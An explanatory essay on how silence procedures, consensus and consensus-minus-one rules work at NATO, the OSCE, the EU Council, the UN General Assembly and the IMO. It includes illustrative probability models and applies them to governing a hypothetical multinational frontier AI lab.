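# Silence procedures and consensus-minus-one rules, and how a joint AI lab could use them

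## How consensus works and how one member can block it

International organisations use silence procedures and consensus-minus-one rules to keep taking decisions when a single member could otherwise stop them. Both address a common situation in diplomacy. Several sovereign states run something together, such as an alliance or a set of observer missions, and must make a decision by a fixed date. All but one agree on the text. No higher authority can order the last member to give way, so what happens next depends on the decision rule that the members accepted when they joined.

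Under consensus, a decision passes if no member objects, and nobody has to vote for it. Unanimity requires a vote in which no member votes against the decision, and some bodies require every member to vote yes, though people often use "consensus" and "unanimity" interchangeably. The U.S. Helsinki Commission (2017), a US government body that monitors security and human rights commitments in Europe, describes consensus as the more tacit of the two. Majority voting requires more than half the votes for a simple majority and a higher share, often two thirds, for a qualified majority. A veto lets one member stop a decision alone. Five of the UN Security Council's fifteen members have one.

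If one state in a body of nine, state F, opposes a proposal, the effect of its opposition depends on the decision rule.

| Rule | What the proposal needs | Fewest members who can block it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simple majority of all members | 5 yes votes | 5 |
| Two-thirds majority of all members | 6 yes votes | 4 |
| Simple majority, with a veto for one member | 5 yes votes and no veto | 1 if it holds the veto, otherwise 5 |
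| Unanimity, abstentions allowed | No vote against | 1, by voting no |
| Unanimity, every member must vote yes | 9 yes votes | 1, by voting no, abstaining or staying away |
| Consensus | No objection | 1, by objecting |

F has a veto in each of the last three rows, but what it takes to block a decision differs. Under the strictest form of unanimity, a decision fails if F's delegate is absent, while under consensus F has to object.

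The effect of blocking a proposal also depends on the default outcome, meaning what happens if the members take no decision or nobody answers. A drafter therefore can't predict that effect from the voting rule alone. Suppose the nine run a monitoring mission whose mandate ends on 31 March unless they renew it. If F objects to renewal, the mission ends. If the mandate instead runs until the nine agree to end it, a single objection from F can keep the mission in place against the wishes of the other eight.

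### NATO and the OSCE

NATO is a military alliance of the United States, Canada and many European countries. Its founding treaty of 1949 contains almost nothing about how the allies make decisions. According to a 2024 memo for the Swedish Defence Research Agency (FOI) by Leo Michel, the Pentagon's director for NATO policy from 2000 to 2002, Article 10 requires unanimous agreement to invite a new member, and Article 11 leaves each state to carry out the treaty under its own constitution. For everything else, from military strategy to the running of agencies, the allies follow established practice. NATO describes consensus as the sole basis for its decisions since 1949, from the North Atlantic Council, its main political body, down through every committee. It holds no votes, so members have no formal way to abstain.

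The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) has 57 participating states, including the United States, Russia and nearly all of Europe. It began as the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe (CSCE), a series of Cold War negotiations between East and West, and took its present name in 1995. Its written consensus rule dates from the preparatory talks in Helsinki in 1973, and *A Contested Consensus Rule* (2022) counts the rule among the pillars of the organisation's identity. The current text, in the *Rules of Procedure of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe* (2006), defines consensus as the absence of any objection from a participating state. A state's absence from a meeting does not count as an objection.

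The CSCE had little to decide in the 1970s and 1980s. Erika Schlager, a lawyer at the US Helsinki Commission, explains in *The Consensus Rule* (2020) that the states used consensus to adopt principles of good behaviour and to fix the date and place of their next meeting. They had no regular schedule, and they understood that no major meeting could end until they had agreed on the next one, so by default the meeting continued when a state held out. After 1990 the states set up a permanent secretariat in Vienna and sent field missions to countries in conflict. They kept the rule that had suited the adoption of principles and applied it to running an organisation with staff. They now need consensus to approve a budget, set each state's dues, appoint the four most senior officials, and launch a mission or choose its head.

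### Why states accept consensus, and what they pay for it

The main attraction of consensus is that no state takes on an obligation against its will. For a military alliance this is close to a condition of membership. When some US senators proposed in 2003 to abolish NATO's consensus rule, Secretary of State Colin Powell answered that no member, the United States included, would let the others make defence commitments on its behalf without its agreement. Some members also need their parliament's approval to send troops, and a vote in Brussels could not bind those parliaments. According to the FOI memo, Germany needs a simple parliamentary majority to send troops on missions outside NATO territory that are not collective defence, and Hungary needs two thirds.

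Consensus also gives a decision more weight. Schlager points out that OSCE commitments are political promises, and that a state which consented to one can't later claim it never agreed. States that joined late had to accept all earlier commitments as a condition of entry, so every member has consented to every commitment.

Small members gain the most from consensus because a larger partner has to win over each of them, but the largest member also has reasons to like the rule. Michel considers what would happen if NATO moved to qualified majority voting. Many small and middle-sized allies would reject a formula based on population, like the EU's, and the allies would probably never approve one that guaranteed the United States could not be outvoted. So both the United States and the smaller allies prefer to keep their vetoes. Because NATO would need consensus to change the consensus rule,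 any one ally can block the change.

The most visible drawback of consensus is delay, which becomes more likely as a body grows. As a crude illustration, suppose that each member independently had a 5% chance of objecting to any given text. About 63% of texts would pass with nine members, but only about 5% with 57. Real organisations do far better because their members do not act independently. Officials sound out governments beforehand and rewrite the text until nobody objects, and at NATO most of the deciding happens before a proposal reaches the Council.

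Rewriting a text until it satisfies every member can also weaken it. The text can go no further than the most reluctant member will accept, so the others may end up with a paper that commits them to very little.

Of the problems with consensus, what Schlager calls hostage taking damages trust the most. A state withholds its consent on one matter to extract something on another, or to punish the others for a decision it disliked. Budgets are a natural target because everything else depends on them. Schlager reports that if one state merely says it will refuse, the OSCE's chair may shelve an important decision without formally tabling it. Formal refusals usually happen behind closed doors, so the public record probably understates how often a single state gets its way. Schlager also warns that if the states kept consensus for the budget but dropped it for some other decisions, a state that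 was overruled could retaliate by blocking the budget.

At NATO, Türkiye and Hungary held up Sweden's accession until early 2024, which infuriated several US senators. Michel replies that enlargement makes up a tiny share of the thousands of decisions the alliance takes every year, and that the consensus rule has done more good than harm over the past decade. Michel's best example of speed is the allies' first use of the treaty's collective defence clause, within 24 hours of the attacks of 11 September 2001. This shows that consensus can be fast, but no ally held out that day, so it is weak evidence about what happens when one does. The OSCE's record with holdouts is more worrying, since its members include states that regard each other as adversaries.

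A 90% threshold can stop one member from blocking decisions in a large body, but not in a small one. In 1994 the OSCE's Parliamentary Assembly, a body of national legislators, proposed "approximate consensus", under which a decision would pass with the support of 90% of the states, provided that they also paid 90% of the budget. With 57 members, this would take 52 states, so five could object without blocking a decision as long as they paid no more than a tenth of the budget. The states never adopted the proposal. In a body of nine, 90% is 8.1 members, which rounds up to all nine, so F could still block a decision alone.

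### Two ways around a single objection

Both devices keep consensus rather than replacing it with voting. Under a silence procedure, a written text is adopted unless a member objects in writing by a set deadline. Under consensus-minus-one, which the CSCE's foreign ministers agreed to in January 1992, the other states may act without the consent of a state whose violations of its commitments are "clear, gross and uncorrected".

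Under a silence procedure, an unanswered proposal becomes a decision once the deadline passes, whereas ordinarily it goes nowhere if a government doesn't answer. F keeps its veto but has to use it in writing and on time. This helps a great deal when a ministry is slow or a delegate has no instructions yet, but not when a government has decided to refuse. At the OSCE, a determined state can even block the use of the procedure, because all members must agree to use it.

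Under consensus-minus-one, if the other eight states accuse F of grave violations, F's objection can't block them. An objection from any of the eight still can, so F needs only one ally among them. This is a large part of why the CSCE has used the rule only once, to suspend Yugoslavia in 1992. Schlager observes that a state in trouble can usually find at least one ally, and that many governments are reluctant to isolate anyone in an organisation meant to keep all sides talking.

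Despite its name, consensus-minus-one does not let eight members overrule a ninth that merely disagrees with them. A rule that let them do so on any subject would be a lone-objector override, which would be far more powerful. In the crude illustration above, with nine members and a 5% chance of objection each, an override would raise the share of texts that pass from 63% to about 93%. It would also remove the protection that led many states to take part.

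### A joint AI lab

Several governments would own and oversee a joint AI lab, which would build frontier AI, meaning models among the most capable of their day. The case for one is largely about scale and independence. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Popa-Fabre, Prud'homme et al., 2025) argues that a partnership of "bridge powers", roughly the mid-sized countries with serious AI capacity, could feasibly build frontier models and is essential to protecting their sovereignty.

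Such a lab would have the OSCE's difficulty to a greater degree, because nearly everything its owners decide would be operational. They would have to approve training runs (the weeks or months of computation in which a model learns from data), release models, hire a director and pay for electricity. Approving a budget or admitting a new member can take months without much harm, but a training run continues through nights and weekends, while the OSCE's Permanent Council, its day-to-day governing body, meets once a week.

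Delay could harm such a lab in two ways. If the owners are slow to approve a run, expensive machines stand idle. One European project, described below, expects to use 100 million hours of processor time a year, equal to about 11,400 chips running nonstop. Waiting a week for one government's answer would waste up to 1.9 million of those hours. The harm could be much worse if the owners are slow to stop something. Engineers might find on a Saturday that a model in training can do something dangerous, or that a released model is helping people attack computer networks. The lab would then need an emergency halt, an order that stops the run or the model at once, before any wider decision. The default outcome matters more here than anything else in the rules, because if the model keeps running until all the owners agree to stop it, one government can keep a dangerous system switched on.

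Some of the hurry may be avoidable. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, argues that a public-private non-profit would be shielded from the commercial and geopolitical pressure to "release or perish". If so, its owners could take longer to decide when to release a system, but a fault in a system already running would still be urgent.

No joint AI lab was operating at the beginning of December 2026, but European governments had just agreed to create something close to one. Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), a non-profit research lab, with the European Commission on 2 December. *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, 2026) reports an agreement to coordinate AI governance that does not include a lab.

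The project starts with more than 1 billion euros, according to the French presidency's announcement, *Europe Launches EFAI* (Élysée, 2026). Private partners, including the chip maker AMD and the German firm Schwarz Digits, have pledged 800 million over five years, and the participating states plan to contribute the processor time. With that much private money involved, it is still unclear how far governments will own or control the lab. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports that the lab will work on frontier models and is expected to start in the second quarter of 2027. The states have yet to set up its legal body, a European Digital Infrastructure Consortium (an EU legal form for projects that several member states run jointly), and the Commission has promised to speed up the approval.

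## Running a silence procedure, step by step

A joint AI lab can copy an existing silence procedure. The fullest model is a three-page annex to the rules of procedure that the OSCE's foreign ministers adopted in 2006. NATO follows its version by custom, and the EU sets out its version in part of one article. The UN General Assembly created one within days when the pandemic stopped its meetings in March 2020.

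### The OSCE's written procedure

Work on a text begins before the silence procedure does. Any state may propose a draft decision, as may the chair, the country that holds the OSCE's one-year chairmanship. Under the OSCE rules, the chair may not put the draft up for adoption until a working group or committee has considered it, or all the states have discussed it in some other way.

By default the states then adopt the decision at a meeting. Using a silence procedure instead requires everyone's agreement, so the chair has to suggest it during a meeting and give the exact time when the silence period will end. If state F refuses the procedure, it doesn't have to reveal whether it also dislikes the text. Absence doesn't count as an objection, so if F's delegate is absent, the others can go ahead, and F can still object in writing before the deadline.

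Right after the meeting, the Secretariat issues an interim text. It has no decision number, and its temporary title shows that the decision is still under a silence procedure. The Secretariat also attaches it to the journal, the official record of the meeting. Every government has the same fixed wording, so nobody can argue afterwards about what the silence covered.

While the silence period runs, any state can stop the decision by writing to the chair. Sending an amendment has the same effect as sending an objection, so a government that wants to change one word must either accept the text as it stands or block all of it, at least for the moment. When a state breaks silence, the chair must immediately tell the others in writing that the decision has not passed. The annex provides for no second round and no referral to a committee, so the chair has to reopen talks or drop the matter.

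If the deadline passes and nobody has written, the chair immediately informs the states in writing that they have adopted the decision. The adoption date is the day the silence period ended, and the decision takes effect that day unless its text sets another date. The Secretariat does not publish the text until the next meeting, but if staff must act sooner, for example to extend contracts at a field mission, the chair may send them the text strictly for internal use.

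At the next meeting the chair announces the adoption, and the Secretariat then issues the final text with any interpretative statements and formal reservations attached. An interpretative statement records how a state reads the decision, and a formal reservation records what it does not accept. A reluctant government can therefore let the deadline pass instead of blocking the decision, and still have its doubts printed with it.

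The rules require states to submit these statements to the Secretariat in writing, but they are vague about when. When the OSCE adopted the rules, Ukraine said it understood them to mean that a state speaks at the first meeting after the silence period, right after the chair's announcement, and cannot add anything once the Secretariat has circulated the final text. That is one government's reading, but it fits the order of steps in the annex.

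### Decisions that belong to the ministers

The steps above apply to the Permanent Council and to the Forum for Security Co-operation, a parallel body for military matters. The annex sets no minimum silence period for either body, so a chair could in principle suggest a single afternoon, but any delegate at the meeting can refuse.

The foreign ministers usually meet only once a year, so they use a silence procedure to take decisions between meetings, and it has an extra step. The chair circulates the draft and waits until the states have reached consensus or come close. The Permanent Council then recommends that the ministers approve the text by silence. The Council normally adopts this recommendation at a meeting. If it uses a silence procedure instead, the ministers' procedure can't start until the Council's silence period has ended.

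The Chairman-in-Office, who is the foreign minister of the country in the chair, next sends the other ministers a letter with the draft attached. The letter goes through the delegations in Vienna as a restricted document and sets an exact deadline at least five days after the date it is sent. The rules don't specify working days, so a letter sent on a Thursday could have a deadline on the following Tuesday. An objection or an amendment breaks silence here too. If nobody sends one, the Chairman-in-Office writes to the ministers again to announce the adoption. The chair also announces it at the next Permanent Council meeting, after which the Secretariat publishes the text, and the ministers hear of it again at their next meeting.

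Ministers may also put a draft under a silence procedure during their own meetings. This is useful when a meeting is about to end and one or two of them still need to consult their governments.

### How the OSCE adopted these rules

The OSCE adopted the 2006 rules through the ministers' procedure just described. On Wednesday 25 October 2006, the Permanent Council took up the fourth revision of the draft. In Decision 744 (OSCE, 2006), it recommended that the ministers adopt the text by silence, with the silence period ending at noon on Wednesday 1 November.

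The Council's official record of that day, in the OSCE's *630ème séance plénière du Conseil* (2006), lists only the chair as speaking on the item. Earlier in the meeting, the United States, Russia, Azerbaijan, Ukraine and Moldova had all spoken about talks on Transnistria, a breakaway region of Moldova. Apparently no country still wanted to dispute the rules, or at least not on the record.

The Chairman-in-Office, Karel De Gucht of Belgium, had to send the letter by Friday 27 October to give the ministers five days. The deadline was noon on All Saints' Day, a public holiday in Vienna and Brussels. De Gucht wrote to the other ministers that same day to say that nobody had broken silence and that the rules were in force.

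De Gucht's letter, which the Secretariat attached to the OSCE's *633ème séance plénière du Conseil* (2006), announced the adoption under paragraph 5 of Annex 1(B). That paragraph had come into force only that day, so the ministers had used a procedure that their written rules did not yet contain. The Permanent Council had, however, presented the new rules as bringing the 1973 text into line with practices that the states had introduced since.

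The Council met at 10:05 the next morning, and the chair opened by announcing the adoption. De Gucht had invited states by letter to make interpretative statements at this meeting, and Ukraine and Russia did so. The United States also spoke. Russia called the rules "a useful, even if modest, step" in reforming the OSCE and asked for further work to codify how the OSCE's institutions and field operations run. The Secretariat then published the rules, dated 1 November, with the two statements attached.

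The procedure took eight days from recommendation to publication. No state opposed the text, so the case shows how the steps fit together but not how they work when a government wants to object.

### NATO's custom

NATO has no public equivalent of the OSCE's annex, and outsiders know its silence procedure mainly from people who have worked with it. Paul Gallis of the US Congressional Research Service found almost no literature on it and relied on interviews with American, European and NATO officials. The fullest description is in Michel's *NATO Decisionmaking*, a paper from late 2006 that the FOI memo later updated.

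The Secretary General, who chairs the North Atlantic Council, or the chair of a committee or working group may circulate a text under a silence procedure. An individual ally can propose a text, but one of these chairs sets the deadline. In Michel's account, the chair decides to use the procedure and members have no chance to refuse its use, whereas any state at the OSCE can. Gallis (2003), in *NATO's Decision-Making Procedure*, adds that NATO may use it for any decision that requires consensus.

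The Council usually uses a silence procedure because ambassadors lack instructions. It normally meets at least once a week, and often some or all of the ambassadors can't give their government's position by the end of the meeting. The procedure lets them consult their capitals, and the Council doesn't have to meet again just to confirm that everyone agrees.

An ally breaks silence by notifying NATO's International Staff in writing before the deadline. Gallis describes a formal letter to the Secretary General, which may be the same step at the highest level. The text then normally goes back to the relevant committee for more work until nobody objects. The Secretary General can talk to the objecting government but cannot overrule it. Michel warns that any official who tried to overrule an ally would probably provoke objections from others, who would worry about losing their own right to object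 later.

NATO has no formal abstention, so an ally that dislikes a text can either object by letter or let the deadline pass. If it stays silent, outsiders can't tell whether its government is enthusiastic or deeply unhappy about the text. Greece's government used this ambiguity over Kosovo in 1999.

By custom, NATO does not publicly reveal which allies broke silence. The objections are probably not anonymous inside NATO, although *To Protect the Pledge*, an article on the site of Columbia University's *Journal of International Affairs*, describes them that way. A government sends its objection to the International Staff in writing, and it is hard to see how a committee could repair the text without learning who objected and why. According to the FOI memo, allies also sometimes leak the positions when they think publicity will help them. The leak can even come from the country that broke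 silence.

The custom makes it easier both to object and to give in. A government can object without the next day's papers reporting it. It can also drop its opposition without explaining itself to the other ambassadors, or to journalists who might portray it as out of step. Gallis thinks the procedure works best when only one government is opposed, because that government may not want to be the only one to send a letter. France, Germany and Belgium all sent letters over Turkey in February 2003, so none of them had to object alone.

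### The EU Council's simplified written procedure

The Council of the European Union, in which ministers from the 27 member states meet, has two ways of deciding on paper. Article 12 of the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision of 1 December 2009 adopting the Council's Rules of Procedure* (2009) covers both. In the ordinary written procedure, ministers vote in writing on an urgent matter. The second is the simplified written procedure, which the rules also call a silence procedure, and it involves no vote. The presidency, which rotates among the member states every six months, may start it for four purposes only:

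- to approve replies to questions from members of the European Parliament;
- to appoint members of two advisory bodies, the Economic and Social Committee and the Committee of the Regions;
- to decide to consult another EU institution or body where the treaties require it;
- to carry out the common foreign and security policy through COREU, the network over which EU foreign ministries exchange messages.

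The presidency sets a period, and the text counts as adopted when it ends unless a Council member objects. The period is normally three working days for the first three purposes. COREU messages have no standard period, so the presidency sets the deadline according to urgency. The first three purposes are mostly routine, while a COREU message can concern a foreign crisis, so ministries may have less time to review the more important texts.

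The Council of the European Union's *Simplified Written Procedure* (2026) is a routine example. In this notice, dated Thursday 23 July 2026, the presidency proposed adopting a batch of replies to written questions. Coreper, the committee of the member states' ambassadors in Brussels, had examined the drafts the day before. The Council's secretariat signed the notice at about 10:00, and members could object by email until 16:00 on Monday 27 July. That gave them a little over four days, or three working days counting the Thursday.

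Breaking silence has less effect in the EU than at NATO or the OSCE, at least on routine subjects. The Council decides by simple majority unless its rules of procedure provide otherwise. If one member objects to a draft reply, the presidency can presumably put the reply on a meeting agenda and let the majority decide, so the objector gains a discussion and some delay. In foreign policy, however, the Council generally needs unanimity, so a member that breaks silence over COREU can usually block the decision at a meeting as well.

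### The UN General Assembly in 2020

The General Assembly has 193 members and can settle contested matters by majority vote. In March 2020 the pandemic prevented it from meeting. Its president, Tijjani Muhammad-Bande, consulted the General Committee, a steering group of the Assembly's senior officers, and reported that the committee generally agreed the Assembly had to be able to make essential decisions. On 24 March he sent all members a letter proposing that the Assembly do so by silence (UN General Assembly, 2020). The silence period for the proposal itself ended at noon on 27 March. In a second letter, Muhammad-Bande (2020) announced that nobody had objected and that the procedure had been in effect since 12:01 p.m.

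So the Assembly, like the OSCE's ministers, approved a silence procedure by silence. *UN Bodies Formalize Silence Procedure for Decision Making During Pandemic*, an article from the International Institute for Sustainable Development, reports that the Assembly's members had already been using a version of it informally to reach agreement.

The UN General Assembly's two-paragraph decision 74/544, *Procedure for taking decisions of the General Assembly* (2020), allowed its president to use a silence procedure when a full meeting was not practicable. The president had to consult the General Committee first and give members at least 72 hours to object. The power lapsed at the end of May unless members extended it, again by silence.

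Under the UN General Assembly's *Step-by-Step process for consideration of draft decisions/resolutions* (2020), the president wrote to all members with the exact deadline, the English text and any information on what the decision would cost. The texts in the other official languages normally appeared on the UN's document system at the same time. A member objected by emailing a letter or a *note verbale*, a formal diplomatic note in the third person. The president then told everyone that silence had been broken, and could send the objections and the text to its sponsors, a committee chair or a facilitator for more talks. A revised draft went through a new silence period of at least 72 hours.

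If nobody objected, members other than the text's sponsors could still publish explanations of their positions. The president sent all members a letter containing any explanations that arrived before the deadline or within an hour after it. For two weeks after the deadline, members could also have explanations posted on an online portal for delegates. These explanations served roughly the same purpose at the UN as interpretative statements do at the OSCE.

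The procedure changed the Assembly more than it would change NATO. According to the guide, no vote was technically possible, so a proposal that a large majority supported would fail if one member objected by email. For a few months, each of the 193 states had a veto it does not normally have.

The UN General Assembly's *Taking note of the resolutions and decisions* (2020) lists 37 resolutions and 34 decisions that members adopted by silence procedure between March and August 2020, including funding for more than a dozen peacekeeping missions on 30 June. Members extended the use of the procedure three times, finally until 31 August. The list leaves out texts that failed, so it doesn't show how often the procedure failed.

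One of those failures concerned the veto itself. On 29 May members had agreed, by silence, to hold elections by secret ballot without a full meeting. In June Muhammad-Bande proposed a way to hold other votes without a meeting, and put the proposal under a silence procedure until 10 a.m. on 19 June. In his next letter (UN General Assembly, 2020), he reported that silence had been broken but did not say by whom. The UN's library entry for the proposal, *Procedure for taking decisions of the General Assembly, excluding elections* (UN General Assembly, 2020), records that the Assembly never adopted it. Once a body has moved to silence, any member that wants to keep its new veto can use it to block a return to voting.

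### The four procedures side by side

| Body | Who starts it | Length of the silence period | What breaks it | Are objectors named? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OSCE Permanent Council | The chair, at a meeting, if no state there objects | No minimum; the chair gives an exact time | One state's written objection or amendment | The rules do not require it |
| OSCE foreign ministers, between meetings | The Chairman-in-Office, after the Permanent Council recommends it | At least five days | One state's written objection or amendment | The rules do not require it |
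| NATO | The Secretary General or a committee chair | The chair decides each time | One ally's written objection | Not publicly, by custom, though allies leak |
| EU Council | The presidency, for four purposes only | Normally three working days; for COREU, as urgency requires | One member's objection | The rules do not require it |
| UN General Assembly, 2020 | The president, after consulting the General Committee | At least 72 hours | One member's letter or *note verbale* | The guide did not require it |

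A chair could abuse a silence procedure, for instance by slipping a controversial text past a ministry on a holiday weekend, and each body limits that risk differently. OSCE states can refuse the procedure every time the chair suggests it. The EU's presidency needs nobody's permission, but it can use the procedure on only four subjects. The General Assembly let its president use it on any subject, but that power expired within about two months. NATO has the loosest arrangement, since a chair can use the procedure at any time and on any subject. It relies on the allies' ambassadors, who work in the same headquarters, meet every week and would quickly make life difficult for a chair who tried to trick them.

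### Bargaining before the clock starts

All four bodies try to settle a text's content before the silence period begins, because nobody can negotiate changes during it. One objection is enough to stop the text, and at the OSCE even a helpful amendment counts as an objection. A chair who starts the period too early therefore learns of a problem through an objection and loses the days already spent.

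The OSCE and the EU have rules requiring preparatory work before a silence procedure starts. OSCE ministers receive a text only after the states have reached or come close to consensus on it and the Permanent Council has recommended it. In the EU, Coreper must examine draft replies to the Parliament and appointments to the advisory bodies before the presidency can start the clock. Article 12 contains no such requirement for COREU, where speed matters more. NATO gets the same result by habit. It says its decisions are usually quick because members consult regularly and often know each other's positions in advance.

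The General Assembly had the hardest time. Social Watch's *COVID-19 & UN Silence Procedure* (2020) points out that its resolutions normally come out of rounds of face-to-face negotiation, which the closure of the UN's headquarters had made impossible. Ambassadors worked from their missions or from home and had 72 hours to consult their capitals. The decision required the president to consult only the General Committee, a small part of the membership. The UN's Economic and Social Council, a smaller body, adopted a parallel procedure on 3 April 2020 that required more consultation beforehand. According to IISD, its bureau members had to consult their regional groups before the president could put a text under silence.

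Because governments bargain over the text first, a silence procedure mostly confirms an existing agreement. It also means the other governments don't have to wait for slow ministries, and it lets a text pass when a government is still unconvinced after the talks but decides not to send a letter of objection.

Because the bargaining happens early, the length of the silence period is also a poor guide to how long a decision takes. The OSCE states rewrote their rules under a mandate from 2005, and the silence period at the end lasted a week at most. Gallis describes how NATO prepared its Bosnia peacekeeping force in the 1990s. Colonel-level representatives of 18 allies met for eight months to draft a document on what forces to send and what each would do. The Military Committee approved it, and then all 19 ambassadors on the North Atlantic Council went through the wording again before agreeing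 to it.

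## Choosing the deadline, the form of objection and the default

Even when members have settled a text beforehand, a silence procedure can go wrong in two ways. A ministry may block a text that nobody opposes by objecting just to gain time. A text may also pass against the wishes of a government whose objection never arrived. Most of a drafter's choices, from the length of the silence period to the number of objections that stop a text, make one of these errors less likely and the other more likely.

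### Nine members and one deadline

In the earlier nine-member example, each member has a 5% chance of having a real objection to any given text. Suppose each also has a 10% chance of missing the deadline, and that all these events are independent. One member's objection then doesn't make another's more likely, and a member that objects is as likely to miss the deadline as one that doesn't. Both percentages are illustrative.

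If all nine governments always answered on time, the 63.0% of texts (0.95⁹) that nobody opposes would pass under any rule that lets one objection block a text.

If every member must say yes by the deadline, each must have no objection and also reply in time, which has a probability of 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855. All nine do so in 0.855⁹, or 24.4%, of cases. In another 38.6% of cases, nobody objects but the text fails because someone didn't reply in time.

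Under a silence procedure, a member stops a text only if it objects and sends the objection in time, which has a probability of 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.045. The text passes if none of the nine members stops it, which has a probability of 0.955⁹, or 66.1%. In about 3.0 of those 66.1 percentage points, or roughly one in 22 of the texts that pass, at least one government had an objection that it did not send in time.

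In this example, counting silence as consent saves 38.6 points of unopposed texts that would otherwise fail, and adopts 3.0 points of opposed ones. A body should require explicit yeses only if it thinks wrongly adopting a text is at least about 13 times as bad as wrongly losing one. For most business it isn't, because the chair can put a failed text forward again the next week, but it easily could be for a decision that nobody can reverse.

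### Deadlines, reminders and extensions

The results depend heavily on how often members miss the deadline.

| Chance that each member misses the deadline | Texts that pass if every member must say yes | Texts that pass under silence | Part of the silence figure that passes despite an unsent objection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 2.5% | 72.6% | 9.5 points |
| 10% | 24.4% | 66.1% | 3.0 points |
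| 5% | 39.7% | 64.5% | 1.5 points |
| 2% | 52.5% | 63.6% | 0.6 points |

A longer silence period can move the lab down the table, but it delays every decision, including those that all nine governments were ready to take on the first day. It may also fail to catch oversights, since an official who overlooks an email for three days may well overlook it for ten. The periods in use roughly match the time governments need to act. The General Assembly and OSCE ministers use three to five days, which is long enough for governments to send their diplomats instructions. Treaties whose amendments may require new national laws allow ten months to two years.

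A reminder is an easier way to reach that official. Suppose that half of the members that miss the deadline have overlooked the text, and the other half have read it but are waiting for instructions. The secretariat could phone every delegation that hasn't confirmed receiving the text the day before the deadline. If the calls reach everyone who overlooked it, each member's chance of missing the deadline falls to 5%, and the share of texts that pass despite an unsent objection falls from 3.0% to 1.5%.

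If governments waiting for instructions have no right to ask for more time, they can either stay silent and risk accepting a text their minister dislikes, or object as a precaution. If all those still waiting object, each member's chance of sending an objection rises from 4.5% to 9.5%, and only 40.7% of texts pass. If they can instead get a short extension, and their instructions arrive in that time, 64.5% pass.

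Extensions would cause delay, since at least one of the nine members would ask for one on about 37% of texts. A sensible rule therefore allows one extension per text, for all members together. If each of the nine could ask in turn for two more days, a text could wait an extra 18 days. The extension should also be automatic on request, because a small delegation that has to persuade the chair may not bother to ask.

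### When members miss the deadline together

The model's weakest assumption is that members miss deadlines independently of one another. Members share holidays, as when an OSCE deadline fell on All Saints' Day in 2006, and they may share a computer network. In an extreme case, the 10% chance of missing the deadline comes from a single event, such as a network outage, that cuts off all nine governments at once. Under the silence procedure, 66.7% of texts then pass, nearly the same as before. But every text whose deadline falls during the outage passes, including the 37% that have at least one opponent.

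Requiring a minimum number of explicit yeses solves this problem. If a text needs five yeses as well as no objection, nothing passes during the outage. When members miss deadlines independently, this requirement blocks few additional texts, and 66.0% still pass. With six required yeses 65.4% pass, but with eight only 50.1% do. However, the rule does little to help a single overworked ministry. Of the 3.0 percentage points of texts with an unsent objection, 2.9 still pass even when six yeses are required. The rule also gives members a new way to stop a text. If the minimum is five, five governments can block a proposal by not answering, without having to object.

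Governments that object may also be more or less likely than others to miss the deadline. A government that feels strongly will keep track of it. If opponents miss the deadline only 1% of the time, the share of texts that pass despite an unsent objection falls to 0.3 points. But a ministry that hasn't read the text doesn't know yet whether it objects. If the governments with something to object to are mostly overstretched, and they miss 30% of deadlines, the share is 9.5 points.

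Many governments also don't want to object alone, as Gallis found at NATO, so objections tend to come in groups or not at all. In the extreme case where all nine always share the same view, 95% of texts pass.

### What an objection has to contain

The OSCE annex doesn't require an objector to give reasons. A drafter could ask for them, which would help the chair fix the text and might embarrass a government holding out for an unrelated favour. But if an objection without good reasons didn't count, somebody would have to judge the reasons, and in a consensus body nobody has that authority. A determined government can also explain itself for years without coming any closer to agreement, as the United States has done at the World Trade Organization (WTO). A workable compromise is to let the objection take effect at once and require the objector to explain it to the other members within a few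 days.

Whether to name objectors is a harder question. *Decision Making in the World Trade Organization* (2005) argues for raising the implicit cost of a veto, which naming objectors does, so that members block consensus only to defend important interests. But it concedes that members differ in their ability to maintain a veto. Pressure that discourages a large state from blocking a budget to extract concessions may be enough to silence a small state with a serious concern. Full anonymity would protect both states, and in a body of nine everyone would probably guess the name anyway. NATO's custom of naming objectors to members but not to the public is a reasonable compromise.

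The OSCE counts amendments as objections, which guarantees that no government is committed to wording it never saw but forces members to accept or reject the whole text. To soften that choice, the rules could let a member send a comment marked as no objection, which the chair may use to correct obvious slips. A substantive amendment would still defeat the text, but the chair could circulate the amended version the same day with a shorter silence period.

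### How many objections it takes: ship safety

A drafter can also require more than one objection to stop a text. If two are required, a lone objector is overridden, and 94.1% of texts pass in the nine-member model. If more than a third of the members must object, which is four of nine, fewer than one text in 2,000 fails. This threshold is hardly a check, except on texts that split the body into camps. Governments have still accepted it for ship safety, after first trying the opposite default.

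Under early conventions of the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, amendments took effect only after a set share of the parties, usually two thirds, had accepted them. Governments adopted amendments to one of these, the 1960 International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS), six times between 1966 and 1973. According to IMO's *Conventions*, none of these amendments received enough acceptances to enter into force. In 1974 governments adopted a new convention that contained all of them, so they evidently found the content acceptable. Most of the missing acceptances were probably due to ministries not getting round to sending them.

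The 1974 convention reversed the default for most of its technical rules, a method the IMO calls tacit acceptance. Under Article VIII, reproduced in i-law's *The Ratification of Maritime Conventions*, the Secretary-General circulates a proposed amendment at least six months before the Maritime Safety Committee considers it. The committee can adopt it by a two-thirds majority of the parties present and voting, provided at least a third of all parties are present. Governments then have two years to object, unless the committee sets a different period of at least one year, also by a two-thirds majority.

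When the period ends, the amendment counts as accepted unless objections have come from more than a third of the parties, or from parties whose merchant fleets make up at least half of the world's gross tonnage. The second test lets a few countries with very large ship registers block an amendment together. Six months after acceptance, the amendment takes effect for every party except those that objected and have not withdrawn their objections.

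Under SOLAS, unlike at NATO, objections that fall short of the threshold exempt only the objectors and leave everyone else free to go ahead. The Secretary-General tells all parties which governments objected, and the others no longer have to recognise certificates from the objectors' ships on matters that the amendment covers. A government that only needs more time can instead exempt itself for up to a year without holding up anyone else, and its ships' certificates remain valid abroad.

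Amendments now generally take effect within 18 to 24 months, according to the IMO. Governments kept the old default for the convention's articles and its first chapter of general provisions, which change only if two thirds of the parties accept the amendment.

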